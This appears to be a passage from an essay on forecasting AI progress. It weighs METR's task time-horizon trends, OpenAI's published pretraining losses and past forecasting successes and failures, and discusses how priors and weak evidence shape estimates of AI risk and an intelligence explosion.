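A forecaster who had assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted 32 hours, which is much closer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's paper, had already noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. But in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a year of fast progress was the start of a new trend. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November growth had not slowed, and METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

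The comparison between seven hours and 27 is not exact, because METR changed its tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even those were too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so METR added much harder ones in November. In March, METR (2026) also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out 60%. If the same corrections applied in November, 27 hours would become about 19 or 11, which is still more than seven.

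The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. One plausible error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time.

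### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. Developers can train models directly on tasks like these, so progress on other kinds of tasks may be slower. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that those three mostly covered programming and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has also tried tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

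Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

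This is strong evidence that an employer cannot judge from a benchmark horizon how much work to hand over to a model, but weaker evidence that models cannot do long tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague for anyone, no model will reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks and suggested that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be further ahead. Still, anyone who used METR's graph to predict what AI would do inside OpenAI would have been badly wrong.

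### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is a language model's initial training on text, before developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for things like correct answers and working programs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He wants AI companies to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

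In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law would lead us to expect a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. The laws can still be right, because they describe what happens for a given training method and budget and don't predict when someone will find a better method.

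The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI, which had struggled with pretraining for about two years, applied two years of ordinary research all at once in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small. If gw is right, the recent rate will not last, and a forecaster who extended it for several years would predict values that are too low.

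Predicting abilities from loss is harder still. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's loss figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The rise from 40% to 47% gives no indication that a model would start to prove new theorems. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

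Loss also doesn't reflect much of what developers do. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to the later stages of training. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, likewise warns that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but broad measures of ability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem.

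Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not say which ones, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, or in almost three years at the earlier pace.

### Forecasts that were too low

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it a 2.3% chance. It happened in July 2025. Their forecast scores 1.91 on Tetlock's scale, where 2 is the worst possible score. AI specialists in the tournament did somewhat better, at 8.6%. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about such a medal in early 2022, when Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%.

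Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss proves little. But superforecasters also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the same tournament. Across four of the tournament's AI tests, they gave the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%.

Even people who expect very fast progress have been surprised. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group later revised its forecast to later dates. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and the group moved its dates earlier again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead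 and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these figures, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this under their most aggressive model was less than 4%.

METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

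### Forecasts that were too high

Predictions have overestimated AI progress at least as often as they have underestimated it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

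Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that expertise helps so little because nobody who predicts the date of human-level AI gets the quick feedback that good judgment depends on. Even careful outsiders could not have told which predictions to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, expected significant progress in one summer. Their forecast would have seemed the most reliable of the time, because they were leaders in computing and had a detailed plan, but it was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider hostile to the field, was much closer to the truth about the AI of his day.

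More recent forecasts have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists five years later. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none.

In these cases, forecasters in recent years have tended to underestimate AI progress on well-defined problems with checkable answers, such as olympiad questions, and to overestimate it in hospitals, on roads and in offices, where a system has to cope with unusual situations and with people. There are too few forecasts to be sure of this pattern, and people remember the most embarrassing ones. But the record does not support the claim that AI capabilities always arrive sooner than expected.

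Armstrong and his colleagues suggest judging whether to trust a trend by asking if it would still have held had history gone slightly differently. Moore's law does fairly well on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. Hanson's pattern of growth through farming and industry does worse, because the industrial revolution might have come centuries earlier or later. METR's trend probably falls between the two. It depends on companies spending rapidly growing sums on AI, and a financial crisis could have interrupted that spending in any year.

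### What ignorance can justify

Some critics treat uncertainty about AI as a reason not to worry. A survey of AI risk skepticism by Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean has a category for them, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". One of its best examples comes from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said in 2015 that designing safety measures for AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His argument is about whether safety work would be useful, and the danger could be real even if the work were useless. The argument is also weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers have AI systems, though not superintelligent ones, on which they can test safety measures.

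Ross Douthat's 2023 newspaper column *Fear of an A.I. Pundit* gives another reason for hesitation. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them, and one sparrow who asks how they will tame it. Douthat points out that the sparrows know what an owl is, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so people who fear one can offer only uncertain, speculative scenarios. He adds that people usually restrain a technology after they have seen what it does, as with the nuclear test ban treaties, which came after Hiroshima.

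Douthat is right about what persuades people. But he accepts that the lack of an analogue does not make the fears wrong, and says one could even argue that it makes a superintelligence more worth fearing. People have also sometimes acted before a disaster happened. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species, although nobody had been hurt, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The biologists had no example of an engineered epidemic, but they knew about ordinary epidemics and understood microbes fairly well, so they had more to go on than AI researchers have with superintelligence.

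If we cannot predict what a more capable system will do, that alone does not show that it will be either disastrous or safe. It might be more dangerous than we think, or it might stall or prove easy to control. To conclude that disaster is likely, we need further premises about what goals the system would have and how much power it could get.

Ignorance can still justify caution, because some mistakes are worse than others. If a company delays a harmless model, it can release it later, but if it releases a model that escapes human control, it may be unable to undo the mistake. Delay can also do harm, since the delayed model might have helped to cure a disease. And the principle needs a limit, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that we cannot rule out. A danger deserves more attention than an invented one only if there is some evidence for it, which leaves the question of how much evidence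 we should demand.

### Who has to make the case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence. He is willing to grant that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

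Growth tends to slow down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. The curve matched past data well, but growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion. Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. To keep Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry had to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

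In Good's intelligence explosion, better AIs would be better at improving AI, a feedback loop the drug industry lacked. Whether this loop accelerates progress depends on its strength. If a 10% improvement in AI produces enough extra research for another 11% improvement, progress speeds up, but if it produces enough for only 9%, progress slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the strength of this loop, with computing power held fixed, as the main question. He thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

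Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair for the claims he discusses. But a superintelligence in the usual sense requires much less than a thousandfold increase in intelligence. Someone could reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect such a system after decades of steady progress. People who promise that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous are also making a prediction that needs evidence.

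Williams starts from a similarly low prior because crazy things rarely happen. But he thinks even the best reasons for skepticism only challenge the enthusiasts' claims about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He finds none of these reasons decisive, so he thinks a responsible skeptic must accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. His view rules out ignoring the subject but gives less guidance on what to do, because a government would act very differently if superintelligence were two years away than if it were eighty.

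### How priors and trends affect the answer

Pinker, who disputes Alexander's idea of a more intelligent machine, dismisses numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He has good reason to be suspicious of them. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no past rate to base an estimate on, and if they did, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments but hardly changed their estimates.

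An example shows how such disagreements can persist. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose three people start with different probabilities for a claim and then see the same evidence.

| Starting probability | After weak evidence (2 times likelier if the claim is true) | After strong evidence (1,000 times likelier) |
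|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% |

All three people come close to agreement if the evidence is strong, but mostly stay near their starting points if it is weak. The evidence about extinction is weak, so a published estimate reveals more about its author's prior than about AI. Refusing to give a number does not solve the problem, because anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster is treating it as more or less likely. Giving a wide range and the reasons for it is more honest.

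Evidence about the next year or two of AI progress is much stronger, because we have trends to extend. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and compares METR's recent doubling time with the older one.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 89 hours | 272 hours | 3.1 |
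| 2 years | 291 hours | 2,740 hours | 9.4 |
| 5 years | 10,300 hours | 2.8 million hours | 273 |

Six months ahead, the two forecasts differ by less than the possible measurement error. Five years ahead, one predicts that AI will do tasks that would take a person about five working years, and the other predicts 1,400 working years. The second number has little meaning, since METR could not time anyone doing such a task. Growth might also level off. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential one, so small differences in the data imply very different ceilings.

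Forecasts of AI research also depend more on assumptions the further ahead they look. Lifland and his colleagues used several methods to estimate when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones, and most pointed to some time between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. Forecasting when superintelligence would follow requires an assumption about how the acceleration continues. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Nobody has yet observed AI research running without people, so we cannot tell from existing data whether it would.
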